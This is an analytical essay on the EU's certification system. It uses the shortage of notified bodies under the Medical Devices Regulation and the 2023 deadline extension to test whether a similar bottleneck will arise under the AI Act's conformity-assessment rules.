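# Notified-body shortages under the EU Medical Devices Regulation as a warning for the AI Act

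## What notified bodies do, and the argument from medical devices to AI

Before a company can sell certain products in the European Union, an outside organisation called a notified body has to check them. Most notified bodies are private firms, paid by the manufacturers whose products they check, and each needs the approval of a member state. In 2017 the EU adopted stricter rules for medical devices and made every notified body in the field apply for approval again. Too few were approved in time, manufacturers waited for certificates, and in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, also relies on notified bodies for some products. Trade associations, certifiers and lawyers have warned since the Act was a draft that the same thing will happen again.

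### From legal requirement to CE mark

The medical device rules and the AI Act share a template, the New Legislative Framework. About thirty EU product laws follow it, according to *Contribution to the Call for Evidence* (2025), a letter to the European Commission from Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices. To see how the template works, suppose a small company in Lyon has written software that reads X-rays and marks suspected fractures for the doctor.

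The company starts from the legal requirements, which are broad. Under the AI Act, for instance, its training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The Act doesn't specify how many X-rays of children's wrists would make a dataset representative. Technical standards provide this detail. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write them, and a standard becomes harmonised once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company without one has to argue from the state of the art, which the law firm Baker McKenzie warns takes significantly more time and money.

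The next step is the conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether the product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. For many products the manufacturer does this alone and signs a declaration. Riskier products, which generally include software that helps doctors diagnose, need a notified body. So the Lyon company signs a contract with a notified body and hands over its technical file, which explains how the software works, how the company trained it, how well it performed and what could go wrong. Specialists at the notified body read the file and send back questions. They also audit the company's quality management system, the written procedures by which it designs, tests and corrects its products. Under the AI Act, they may also ask for the training, validation and testing data and run their own tests, two of the additions to their work listed in Team-NB's April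 2025 position paper, *European Artificial Intelligence Act*.

If the file meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate. The company then signs its declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and may sell it in every EU country. Without the certificate, it cannot lawfully apply the mark or sell the product. The company remains responsible for the product throughout. Auditors return periodically, and a significant change to the software can require a new assessment.

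### Two queues

Even a notified body with expertise in X-rays can take the Lyon company's file only if a member state has designated it, which means approved it for that particular law and those types of product. The national notifying authority examines the applicant's staff, independence and procedures, and monitors it after designation. Designations under the old device rules did not carry over to the new ones, and a designation for medical devices does not cover the AI Act.

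Two queues can therefore form: a designation queue, in which certifiers wait for authorities, and a certificate queue, in which manufacturers wait for certifiers. People often use "notified body shortage" to mean both, though their causes and remedies differ. The designation queue grows when national laws come late or authorities lack staff, and lawmakers can shorten it, for example by letting older designations count. The certificate queue grows when notified bodies have too few specialists, or when manufacturers send in incomplete files, which Team-NB says lead to extra rounds of review. Governments cannot end this second queue by decree, because that requires hiring, training and better paperwork.

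Delays in designating certifiers lengthen the wait for certificates, because every manufacturer has to apply to the few already designated. In the extreme case, the Lyon company could have a finished tool, a complete file and the fee ready, but find no organisation in Europe with the legal power to assess it. Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulatory science in Dresden, told Medical Device Network in 2026 that the obstacle under the AI Act was the designation of certifiers, not the certifiers themselves.

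### The two laws

The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) covers products from wound dressings to pacemakers, as well as software with a medical purpose. The EU adopted it in 2017, alongside a sister regulation for laboratory tests, to replace directives from the 1990s. It has applied directly in all member states since 26 May 2021, as *AI Robotics in Healthcare Between the EU Medical Device Regulation* records. The new rules demanded more evidence from manufacturers and brought more products under outside assessment. Legacy devices, those with certificates under the old directives, could stay on sale only until a fixed date. By then, each needed a new certificate from a newly designated notified body.

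The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its main product requirements apply to high-risk AI systems and cover areas such as risk management, data, record-keeping and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as sorting job applications (Annex III), or because of the product it is or belongs to (Annex I). The fracture tool is high-risk under Annex I because it is a medical device that already needs a notified body under the Medical Devices Regulation. Its maker faces one combined assessment under both laws. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I. In July 2026 the EU moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 through the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The lawmakers said this was mainly because standards, guidance and the national authorities were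 late.

### The argument

Put as an argument, the warning has three premises.

1. The device shortage came from the way the EU introduced the MDR, with fresh designation of every certifier, stricter rules and a fixed deadline all at once. Bad luck did not cause it.
2. The AI Act will send many systems to notified bodies.
3. Member states will designate notified bodies for AI too slowly, and those bodies will be too slow to find staff.

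The conclusion is that Europe should expect queues, delayed products and postponed deadlines.

Those who give the warning rarely spell out these steps. Most go straight from "it happened with devices" to "it will happen again", but laying out the steps makes it easier to see where the argument could fail. If the pandemic caused most of the device shortage, the MDR's history is weak evidence about AI. If most high-risk systems never need a notified body, a few certifiers may be enough, even if they arrive late. And if device certifiers can take on AI work with little extra formality, there may be almost no queue for designation.

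The EU has already postponed the deadlines, as one part of the conclusion anticipated, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks. The high-risk rules did not yet apply to anyone, so no manufacturer had missed a deadline for lack of a certificate. The missing standards would also have been a problem even with enough certifiers.

### Who makes it, and what they want

Team-NB gave this warning before the Act was adopted. It published papers on the Commission's draft in October 2021 and December 2022, according to QbD Group's *New revision of Team-NB Position Paper on European AI Act*. BioWorld's *Team-NB blasts EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act as a roadblock to innovation* paraphrases one of its early criticisms, that the law would "resurrect the backlog of applications" by putting burdensome new requirements on notified bodies.

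Erik Vollebregt, a founding partner of the Dutch firm Axon Lawyers who specialises in medical technology, described a "regulatory lasagna", with each new EU law adding a layer on top of the device rules. Speaking about the draft Act on a conference panel in Brussels, he said that "the AI regulation still needs some calibrating" and asked whether a legal framework for physical products suited AI at all. The reporter's summary in Medtech Insight's *Europe’s ‘Regulatory Lasagna’* is that the extra layers could compound notified bodies' capacity problems. The panel was probably the one of 10 October 2022 described in MedTech Europe's *AI in medical technologies* (2022). An unnamed regulatory expert there, probably Vollebregt, observed that the notified bodies for AI devices were "yet to be determined".

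Vollebregt was still using the lasagna image three years later. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Treat AI Act as part of EU ‘regulatory lasagna’ for devices*, reported his complaints from a conference in Rotterdam, most of which concerned paperwork. For example, the MDR refers to "manufacturers" where the AI Act refers to "providers", and the two laws require different quality systems. He also mentioned talks about giving device certifiers an additional code for AI, which might make designation faster. The reporter, rather than Vollebregt, made the explicit comparison that companies might end up back where they were when there were too few notified bodies for the MDR. The layering of laws therefore supports the argument only in part. More layers make each file slower to assess, which lengthens the queue for certificates, but they do not show that designation will be late. Vollebregt's work centres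 on device companies, and he has also been an outside expert for the Commission on revising the Act.

The plainest statements of the argument from medical devices to AI date from October 2025, when the Commission was collecting views for what became the Digital Omnibus. They are lobbying documents, and each makes a request. *Simplification* (2025), from the German association of device manufacturers, BVMed, draws the lesson from the MDR that such complex frameworks need far more time and that "deadlines had to be extended several times". BVMed called the system under the AI Act "currently not operational" and asked for at least 24 more months, though devices eventually got 12.

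BVMed also gave figures that complicate its warning. It counted 51 notified bodies with an MDR designation, almost all of them authorised to assess medical software, and argued that they should not have to go through a full new designation. If that is right, the expertise to assess the Lyon company's fracture tool largely exists already and the bodies lack legal permission to use it, which would make this shortage much easier to end than the MDR's.

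Team-NB and NBCG-Med, the coordination group of device certifiers, warned the Commission in a letter of 13 October 2025 that a lack of notified bodies would "massively hinder" the application of the Act. They added that long waits would keep new AI systems off the market. Taylor's *Euro Roundup* (2025) repeated the phrase "massively hinder" in the trade press ten days later. Team-NB wanted authorities to appoint certifiers through the existing frameworks, and it questioned how detailed the qualification requirements for specialists need to be. It also asked for compensation mechanisms, including rules for billing the extra work that incomplete files and repeated tests create, so that no notified body has to close for economic reasons.

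Only six months earlier Team-NB had sounded calmer about staffing. Its April position paper contains the sentence "we expect a smooth building of capacities", on the ground that its members had assessed AI in devices for years. What worried the association then was the designation queue: several member states had not passed the laws under which a certifier could even apply, and some officials doubted that an extension of existing designations would be allowed at all. The April paper is the more precise of the two, and it supports only half of the third premise. It gives good reasons to expect slow designation and some reason to doubt slow staffing. (By May 2026, with the postponement agreed, Team-NB was predicting capacity problems as well.)

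Manufacturers have given the strongest version of the warning. *Experts look for relief from EU AI Act for medtech industry* (Al-Faruque, 2025) quoted Leo Hovestadt of Elekta, a maker of radiotherapy equipment, as saying that AI devices could not reach the market "because no one is going to inspect them". He proposed repealing the Act for medical devices. Alexander Olbrechts of MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' European association, which had lobbied for later deadlines, was milder. Asked what would happen if the Commission made no substantive changes, he said that "the world would not end", though the way forward would be long and complex.

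Law firms have turned the comparison into advice. Bristows, a London firm, gave the fullest version in about 2024, blaming the MDR's disruption on unrealistic timetables, a shortage of notified body capacity, late and ambiguous guidance, inconsistent interpretation between countries, and an over-optimistic schedule for a database. It thought each of these was likely to recur under the AI Act, and it already saw a "disastrous shortage of competence and capacity" at notified bodies. This is close to the first and third premises, but Bristows gave no count of certifiers or applications to support its claim of a shortage. Baker McKenzie told makers of AI devices to plan for "(inevitable)" delays and to ask their notified body now whether it means to seek designation under the AI Act, since some do not. That advice is sensible even if the forecast is wrong, but it is also marketing, because the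 firms sell help with compliance.

Agreement between certifiers, who sell assessments, and manufacturers, who buy them, is limited evidence of a coming shortage, because predicting one is useful to both. Certifiers can cite it when they ask for easier designation; the certifier BSI (2026), for example, wanted a single application and assessment procedure for notified bodies. Manufacturers can cite it when they ask for more time or an exemption. The two groups disagree about the exemption. The Commission proposed in December 2025 to take medical devices out of the AI Act's direct scope, and Parliament's public health committee voted on the wider MDR reform on 3 December 2026. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of certifiers whose members would lose work under such changes, responded the same day that fewer independent tests and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

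The best support for the warning comes from the European Commission, which drafted the Act. In its Omnibus proposal of November 2025, the Commission acknowledged "delays in designating national competent authorities and conformity assessment bodies". This admission helped its case for a postponement, but it also meant conceding that its own timetable had failed, so slow designation is hard to dispute. The admission does not show how many AI systems will need a notified body. People in the device sector tend to assume that many will, because so many of their own products already do.

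## The medical device shortage and the 2023 extension

Europe had plenty of experienced device certifiers when it adopted the MDR in 2017. Of the 51 notified bodies that member states had designated under the new law by October 2025, 45 had already been designated under the old directives, according to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025). But each had to be approved again by an authority before it could issue MDR certificates, and the old certificates were all going to lapse by the same day in May 2024. The first premise is that this design caused the shortage. The evidence mostly supports that, although manufacturers also caused much of the delay, and by 2025 the notified bodies were complaining of too little work.

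### How the queues formed

Notified bodies could apply for designation from November 2017. The British arm of BSI was the first to be designated, in January 2019, and Germany's TÜV SÜD followed in May. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) lists 18 designated bodies in 2020, 25 in 2021, 36 in 2022 and 42 in 2023. In January 2023, when the Commission proposed extending the deadline, the number was still 36. Another 26 applications were under way, only three of them at an advanced stage.

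The EU had deliberately made designation harder. The manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse had for years filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade material its notified body had approved, and national authorities differed widely in how they supervised certifiers. Under the MDR, a national authority first reviews the application, and then a joint team of Commission and national experts assesses the applicant. The applicant draws up a plan to correct any problems they find, and the national authority must approve the corrections and consider the joint team's opinion before deciding whether to designate the applicant.

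The whole process took an average of 842 days for bodies that had finished by December 2021, and 1,041 days for those that had finished by 2025. The average probably rose because it includes applicants only once they finish, so the slow ones were added later. The Commission sees an improvement because the bodies that applied most recently and succeeded needed 745 days, but that figure leaves out slower recent applicants, which have not finished yet.

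The slowest part of the process lay with the applicant and its national authority, not the joint team. Checking and approving the applicant's corrections on site took a median of 245 days, and another 197 passed between the joint team's opinion and the national authority's decision, a step that also lies with the applicant's side. Most of the faults that assessors found concerned applicants' procedures and resources, so the certifiers are partly responsible for their own delays.

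A notified body has to repeat the whole procedure to add another type of device to its designation. The Commission counted nine such requests by 2025, and authorities had completed three of them.

Meanwhile, more products needed a certifier, including reusable surgical instruments, whose makers had previously declared conformity themselves, and some products with no medical purpose, such as dermal fillers. Certifiers also had extra clinical evidence to review, and they had to assess every legacy device that its maker wanted to keep selling. When the pandemic struck, the EU postponed the start of the MDR from May 2020 to May 2021 but kept the 26 May 2024 deadline for legacy devices.

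### Projecting the pace to May 2024

The Commission began surveying notified bodies in 2021 and later paid a consortium to continue the surveys. The results appear in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, 921 of them in the previous six months. At that pace, about 154 a month, notified bodies would have issued some 2,900 more in the 19 months left until May 2024, for a total of roughly 4,900.

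The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) reports that 21,376 old certificates were due to expire between January 2023 and 26 May 2024, although its yearly figures add up to 21,406. Four in five would expire in the last five months. To replace them all in time, notified bodies would have had to issue more than 1,100 new certificates a month, about seven times their rate at the time.

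The notified bodies themselves forecast about 7,000 certificates by May 2024. They too assumed an unchanged pace, so they must have measured it differently, but even 7,000 would have covered only a third of the expiring certificates. Old and new certificates don't match one to one, since some old products were being phased out and some new certificates went to new products, but these differences seem unlikely to close a gap this large.

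Notified bodies did speed up, as the institute's later figures show:

| Date | Applications filed | Certificates issued | Certificates per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 6,188 | 1,069 | – |
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 | 154 |
| June 2023 | 13,177 | 3,899 | 239 |
| February 2024 | 20,424 | 6,978 | 385 |
| June 2024 | 25,987 | 8,900 | 481 |
| October 2024 | 28,037 | 10,497 | 399 |
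| October 2025 | 33,175 | 17,549 | 588 |

The straight-line projection was therefore too pessimistic, but without an extension most of the old certificates would still have expired with nothing to replace them.

By October 2025 applications exceeded certificates by 15,626, but only part of this gap was backlog. The institute's count of applications includes 918 that notified bodies refused, an unstated number that manufacturers withdrew or moved to another body, and 7,367 requests to change an existing certificate. Only about 10,600 of the certificates were first-time certificates. Excluding changes from both counts and subtracting the refusals leaves roughly 14,000 first applications without a certificate, though this figure still includes withdrawn applications. Many of the 14,000 were not late, because most notified bodies take more than a year to issue a new certificate covering both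 a product and its maker's quality system, and the makers of legacy devices now have until 2027 or 2028.

Small changes in these figures mean little. In a later round of the survey, the Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026) counted 52 notified bodies, 18,010 certificates and 32,898 applications in February 2026. The cumulative number of applications had fallen because a few bodies had changed how they count.

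### What Regulation 2023/607 did

The Commission proposed the extension on 6 January 2023, without a dedicated impact assessment because the matter was urgent. Regulation 2023/607 entered into force ten weeks later, on 20 March. It gave legacy devices more time, with shorter extensions for riskier ones. Devices in class III, the highest-risk class, and most implants in class IIb have until 31 December 2027. Other legacy devices that need a notified body have until 31 December 2028.

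The European Commission's *Q&A on practical aspects related to the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2023/607* (2023) explains the conditions for the extra time. By 26 May 2024, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body and have a quality management system that met the MDR. It then had to sign an agreement with the notified body by 26 September 2024. The device had to keep meeting the old directive, pose no unacceptable risk, and undergo no significant change in design or purpose. If these conditions were met, old certificates stayed valid automatically. For a manufacturer that did not apply, the transition ended in May 2024 as originally planned.

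Notified bodies did not have to review an application in full before signing. This made the September deadline achievable, but it also let a manufacturer secure several more years with a file that was far from finished.

The regulation also abolished the "sell-off" date of 27 May 2025, after which distributors could not have supplied old stock, even if the manufacturer had placed it on the market lawfully. Lawmakers removed the limit so that nobody would have to throw away safe devices.

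None of this helped new products. If the Lyon company had finished its fracture tool in 2023, it would still have needed an MDR certificate before its first sale.

### The pandemic and the manufacturers

*Medical devices*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, attributes the extensions to "ongoing capacity bottlenecks of the notified bodies". In the recitals in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2023/607* (2023), EU lawmakers also mention the pandemic and the many manufacturers, especially small ones, that were not ready for the new requirements.

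The pandemic made matters worse by disrupting on-site audits and clinical studies, and authorities moved staff to urgent work on tests, masks and ventilators. But it reached Europe more than two years after notified bodies could first apply. Designation took 842 days on average, so a body that applied on the first possible day and took that long would have been designated in mid-March 2020, with ten weeks to begin certifying before the MDR was originally due to start. The average may overstate the delay in normal times, because some of those designations ran into the pandemic. Still, even the fastest applicant needed about 14 months, and the timetable left almost no slack for a body that took the average time.

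The case against the manufacturers is stronger. By October 2022 they had filed 8,120 applications, while more than 21,000 certificates were about to expire. Having more notified bodies would not have helped with applications that manufacturers had not filed. Some manufacturers may have held back because they could not find a notified body to take them. The survey leaves out contacts before a formal application, so its figures cannot show how often this happened.

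The files that manufacturers submitted were often incomplete. In October 2025, only 14 of the 51 notified bodies reported that more than half of submissions were complete. According to Team-NB's surveys, about 75% of files in 2023 lacked half the necessary information, and 65% still lacked at least half in 2025. Notified bodies have an interest in blaming manufacturers for delays, but the division of certification time also suggests that manufacturers contributed to them. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* reports that manufacturers accounted for 58% of the time on average and notified bodies for 42%, based on a survey that the Commission released in August 2025.

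When notified bodies refused applications, the reason they cited most often (229 times) was that the device fell outside their designation. They cited an incomplete application 149 times and their own lack of resources 26 times. Any one manufacturer therefore had fewer bodies to choose from than the total number designated.

Poor preparation was also partly a result of how the EU introduced the MDR. Companies had to complete their files while authorities were still explaining the rules. The EU's coordination group for medical devices has issued more than 100 guidance documents since 2017, and only about 40% of respondents to the Commission's consultation thought they brought legal clarity. The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form. More notified bodies would have helped but would not have been enough, because the EU created a short period in which everyone had to act at once, the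 pandemic disrupted it, and many manufacturers applied late with incomplete files.

### Too few applications

Notified bodies responded to the shortage by hiring. Five days before the original deadline, Al-Faruque (2024) reported in *Notified bodies concerned with lack of MDR/IVDR applications as deadlines approach* that in 2023 notified bodies had added assessment staff and increased their subcontractors by 10.2%. Some of these specialists lacked work because manufacturers had asked to put applications on hold or were slow to answer questions. Gert Bos of the consultancy Qserve said there were apparently enough people to do the assessments, and described "massive procrastination" by manufacturers in submitting their files.

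The May 2024 application deadline produced a rush. Manufacturers filed 5,563 applications between February and June 2024, then 2,050 in the next four months and 452 in the four after that. Filings jumped again in spring 2025 and then almost stopped, though changes in how applications were counted make the pattern less clear.

In 2025 the notified bodies cut staff. Eglovitch (2026), in *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, reported an 8% fall in employees who carry out assessments and a 21% fall in subcontractors. Team-NB (2026) said its members had laid off staff to keep operating, and warned that some might still have to close and that a new assessor takes 12 to 18 months to train. RAPS's *Notified body group raises safety concerns about targeted MDR/IVDR revision* reports Team-NB's explanation for the cuts. Notified bodies had increased their staff by about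 10% a year and doubled their auditors, but now perhaps had too many because manufacturers were waiting for a reform that would lighten the requirements.

Team-NB was campaigning against parts of that reform, so it had reason to stress the damage, but the risk it describes is real. The extension removed the urgency for manufacturers, which cost notified bodies part of the income that pays for assessors. If many companies again wait until shortly before the deadline, in 2027 or 2028, to submit their files, there will be fewer assessors to review them, and that workforce cannot grow quickly. In a survey from late 2024, 14 of 50 notified bodies said that fewer than a quarter of their clients had finished certifying all the devices they intended to keep. The Commission itself concluded that the extensions relieved the immediate danger of shortages but did little about the underlying problems.

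### Withdrawn products

Nobody knows how many devices left the European market, because the EU has never had a complete register of the devices on sale. The Commission concluded that it could not credibly estimate the new rules' effect on availability.

The evidence comes mostly from surveys. Nearly 60% of healthcare professionals had faced device shortages in the previous three years, and 61% of European hospital pharmacists reported shortages in their hospitals. Broken supply chains could explain some of these shortages. A study by the consultancy EY for the Commission, which Eglovitch also cites, found that more than half of device companies in the EU had reduced their product ranges to cope with the MDR and its sister regulation. Devices for rare conditions seem particularly at risk. In a 2024 survey by MedTech Europe, only 52% of manufacturers intended to move such devices to the MDR,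 and 29% planned to move none.

These figures suggest that patients lost some products because of the MDR, but they are weak evidence that the queue for certification was the cause. Manufacturers who dropped devices mostly gave commercial reasons, such as low sales or revenue that did not justify the approval. In one survey, companies put the full cost of their latest quality-system certificate at about €883,000 on average, while notified bodies reported average fees of about €49,000 for the same kind of certificate. The samples differ and the averages are rough, but most of the money apparently went on evidence and staff. A company facing such a bill might have dropped a slow-selling product even if a notified body had been available immediately.

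More direct measures of shortages are small or ambiguous. Since January 2025, manufacturers have had to warn authorities before they interrupt or end the supply of a device if that could harm patients. The Commission counted 40 warnings, about a third of them for devices without an alternative. National authorities also granted 750 exemptions from the normal MDR assessment, sometimes several for the same device, which will have kept some products available. Notified bodies withdrew 1,090 certificates in 2025, but for reasons ranging from a manufacturer going out of business to a failed audit, so this is not a count of products lost to delay.

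### The reform proposal of December 2025

On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed taking medical devices out of the AI Act's direct scope as part of a wider revision of the device rules. Lawmakers had not yet voted on the revision as of May 2026. The Commission acknowledged that having few notified bodies at the start had created bottlenecks. There are now 51, and much of the Commission's remedy is to reduce the work each certificate requires.

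In *Impact on MDR & IVDR Technical Documentation*, the consultancy NAMSA expects the proposal to remove duplicate documentation and change how deeply notified bodies review technical files. Mature technologies and niche products would get their own routes. Manufacturers would still have to show that their devices meet the same basic safety and performance requirements.

According to GMP Publishing's *Team-NB opportunities and concerns in the MDR/IVDR revision*, Team-NB welcomes special routes for breakthrough devices and for those that treat rare conditions, but fears that fewer audits and a lighter review of technical files could harm patients. It also dismisses the Commission's estimate of €2.1 billion in savings as unrealistic, because all notified bodies together earned only €475 million in 2024. That comparison proves little, because manufacturers could save far more on their own staff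 and studies than they pay notified bodies if fees are as small a part of the cost of certification as the surveys suggest. Team-NB's prediction that submissions will keep falling until lawmakers have voted is easier to believe.

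## How much outside assessment the AI Act requires

Under the AI Act, providers assess their own systems for most high-risk uses of AI, including those in hiring, education and credit. The second premise, that the Act will send many systems to notified bodies, is therefore wrong for these uses. The Act requires a notified body mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed one under another law.

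### The routes in Article 43

Article 43 of the Act determines who assesses a high-risk system. Software for ranking job applicants, for example, is high-risk because employment is one of the areas listed in Annex III, and the company that sells it must use internal control. The company checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, all without a notified body. The same procedure applies to tools that mark exams, score borrowers or help judges research the law. Some tools in these areas don't need even internal control because they perform a narrow procedural task and don't materially influence a decision. A program that only converts CVs to a common format would probably be exempt for this reason.

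The rules are stricter for biometric systems that identify people at a distance, such as stadium cameras that check faces against a watchlist, and for those that sort people into categories by their biometric data or infer their emotions. They don't cover the face scan that unlocks a phone. If a company selling a covered system has fully applied harmonised standards, or the common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place, it may choose between internal control and a notified body. Otherwise it needs a notified body, which audits its quality management system, examines the technical documentation and keeps checking after certification. Separate rules apply to systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities.

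The Lyon company's fracture tool goes through the MDR's assessment procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added. Other products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and toys, go through the procedures in their own laws, with the same requirements added. If a product also has a use listed in Annex III, as a medical device that reads patients' emotions might, the procedure in its product law takes precedence.

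Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work at Germany's national accreditation body, mapped the procedures in all the Section A laws. Their paper, *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, describes the law as it stood just before the Digital Omnibus changed it. They found that for some products a notified body could examine the AI system without ever auditing the company's quality management system. This matters because an AI system's behaviour can change after the sale, and a one-time inspection reveals little about how the company will respond. The Commission's draft of the Omnibus would have created the opposite gap by letting a notified body audit the company without examining the system. The text the European Union adopted in July 2026 requires both. The Omnibus therefore added work for products whose certifiers did not already audit quality systems, though medical device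 certifiers usually did.

General-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, need no notified body because the Act requires conformity assessment only for high-risk systems. A company that builds a hiring tool on such a model uses internal control for the tool. If a model's developer builds its own biometric system on it and that system needs outside assessment, the Omnibus makes the Commission's AI Office responsible. But the Commission must have a notified body do the assessment, at the developer's expense, so these systems would wait for the same notified bodies as any others.

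### Whether Europe needs AI certifiers at all

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that Europe might never need notified bodies specific to the AI Act. If so, there could be no shortage of such bodies. Under the draft, most providers of Annex III systems would assess themselves, and products would go to the certifiers that already handled them. Providers of biometric systems could also assess themselves once harmonised standards existed.

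The final text has the same structure. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the Act's own notified-body procedure applies only to biometric systems whose providers have not fully applied standards or common specifications. A new firm that certified only stand-alone AI would therefore have one small group of customers, and it could lose many of them once the standards arrived.

However, the standards are late. If they are still missing on 2 December 2027 and the Commission has not adopted common specifications, every provider of a new biometric system on this route will need a notified body, even if it would have preferred internal control. Late standards increase the demand for assessors and leave them without agreed criteria. The extra demand should be temporary, and there are probably far fewer makers of such systems than of medical devices.

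The objection also leaves out products, where most of the assessment work is likely to be. Most medical AI already needs assessment by a notified body, and those bodies must now also apply for designation under the AI Act. Even if Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius are right that Europe needs no new AI certifiers, the existing ones could still lack the designation or staff they need.

### Longer files rather than more files

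The AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk only if the MDR already requires a notified body to assess that device. The high-risk rules don't apply if the manufacturer may declare conformity itself, as it can for the lowest-risk devices. The Act therefore doesn't increase the number of medical devices that need a notified body.

The MDR exempts most custom-made devices from outside assessment, even those in its highest risk class. Because of this link, AI in those devices also escapes the AI Act's high-risk rules, which Jacobs and colleagues consider a legislative failure that needs urgent correction. If they are right, the Act, if anything, sends too few devices to notified bodies to meet its own aims.

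The AI Act does add to the technical documentation. *EU MDR and IVDR poised to remain main framework for medical AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Osborne Clarke, lists what the documentation may have to include: the model's architecture and training, data governance, stress-test results, and a plan for monitoring the system after sale. People disagree about how much of this is new. Stephen Gilbert told Medical Device Network that a responsible company with a quality management system was probably doing most of it before the AI Act. Alexey Shiryaev of the certifier DNV said in the same article that the AI obligations add complexity when demand on notified bodies is already high.

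The percentage increase in assessment work can be much smaller than the percentage of files that involve AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that one device file in ten involves AI and each of those takes 50% longer to assess. The total work then rises by 5%. Even if half of all files involved AI, the increase would be 25%.

A small increase in work can still cause a queue if only a few people can do it. An assessor who specialises in hip implants can't easily take over the assessment of an AI device when the AI specialist is busy. Christian Espinosa, whose company sells cybersecurity services to device makers, thinks it may be presumptuous to assume that notified bodies can handle AI. He expects more of them to specialise, and his company has dealt with one that has decided to take only software and AI devices.

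### Systems already on the market

The AI Act differs most from the MDR in how it treats existing products. The MDR required a new certificate for a legacy device even if it had not changed. Under Article 111(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply can stay there without a new assessment, and the Act's requirements apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. The recitals of the Omnibus extend this to later units of the same type and model. If the stadium company lawfully sells one camera system in November 2027, it can keep selling identical ones.

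Notified bodies will therefore have to assess new and redesigned systems, rather than everything on the market at once. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. This exception could be important for medical AI, because many European hospitals are public. It is unclear from Article 111(2) whether they count as public authorities, but if they do, medical-device notified bodies would face a fixed deadline for existing systems too.

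The exemption also helps software less than hardware. Suppose the Lyon company starts selling its fracture tool in spring 2028, a few months before the rules for Annex I apply. That autumn it fixes a bug that crashed the program on old computers. In 2029 it retrains the model on more X-rays of children, and in 2030 it extends the tool from wrists to spines.

The bug fix should not end the exemption, because the article refers to "significant changes". One sentence in the recitals limits the exemption to systems whose design "remains unchanged", but a recital cannot override an article. The extension to spines almost certainly counts as significant, because it changes what the tool is for.

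Retraining is harder to classify. The tool has the same purpose and looks the same to the doctor, but it may now work better for some patients and worse for others. The recitals of the original Act equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. This definition fits the fracture tool badly because the tool has never had an assessment under the AI Act in which the company could have planned for retraining.

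The exemption may therefore not last long for software that its maker retrains every year. The resulting work would still be spread over several years as makers redesign their products, and the MDR may require the notified body to review those changes anyway.

The exemption also gives companies a reason to hurry, because a new device must be lawfully on sale before 2 August 2028 to qualify, and it needs its MDR certificate by then. That date falls between the two MDR deadlines for legacy devices, at the end of 2027 and the end of 2028, when notified bodies may be busiest. Once a device is exempt, its maker has a reason not to update an outdated model.

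### How the Digital Omnibus narrowed demand

The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a "safety component", the main test for whether AI inside a larger product is high-risk. AI that only adds convenience, improves performance or automates a task unrelated to safety no longer counts. AI whose failure would endanger health or safety still counts, however its maker describes it. In a lift, software that stops the doors from closing on someone would count, but software that predicts where passengers are waiting would not. The change does not affect the fracture tool, which is itself a medical device, not a component of one.

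The Omnibus also settled a dispute about products such as toys and some boats, whose makers can avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. Jacobs and colleagues argued that AI in these products was high-risk under the original Act but that makers kept their choice of procedure. They noted that on a literal reading it was not high-risk, because outside assessment was never strictly compulsory. The Omnibus confirms that manufacturers keep this choice when their product includes high-risk AI, but to avoid a notified body they must also apply harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for the system. Until these exist, the option is of little use, so late standards push toymakers towards notified bodies, as they do makers of biometric systems.

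The Omnibus made its biggest change to machinery, which it moved from Section A to Section B, so most of the AI Act no longer applies to it directly. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation itself still requires a notified body to assess machines in which self-evolving, machine-learning systems ensure safety, but certifiers of these machines will no longer need a designation under the AI Act.

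### The proposal to move medical devices

The MDR revision that the Commission proposed in December 2025 would move medical devices to Section B as well. Parliament backed this move by a large majority on 26 March 2026, as Medical Device Network reported, but the final Omnibus left devices in Section A. Parliament's public health committee largely kept the Commission's proposal when it voted on the revision on 3 December, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband complained that day about exemptions from the AI Act, which suggests that the committee kept the move to Section B. Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on a final law.

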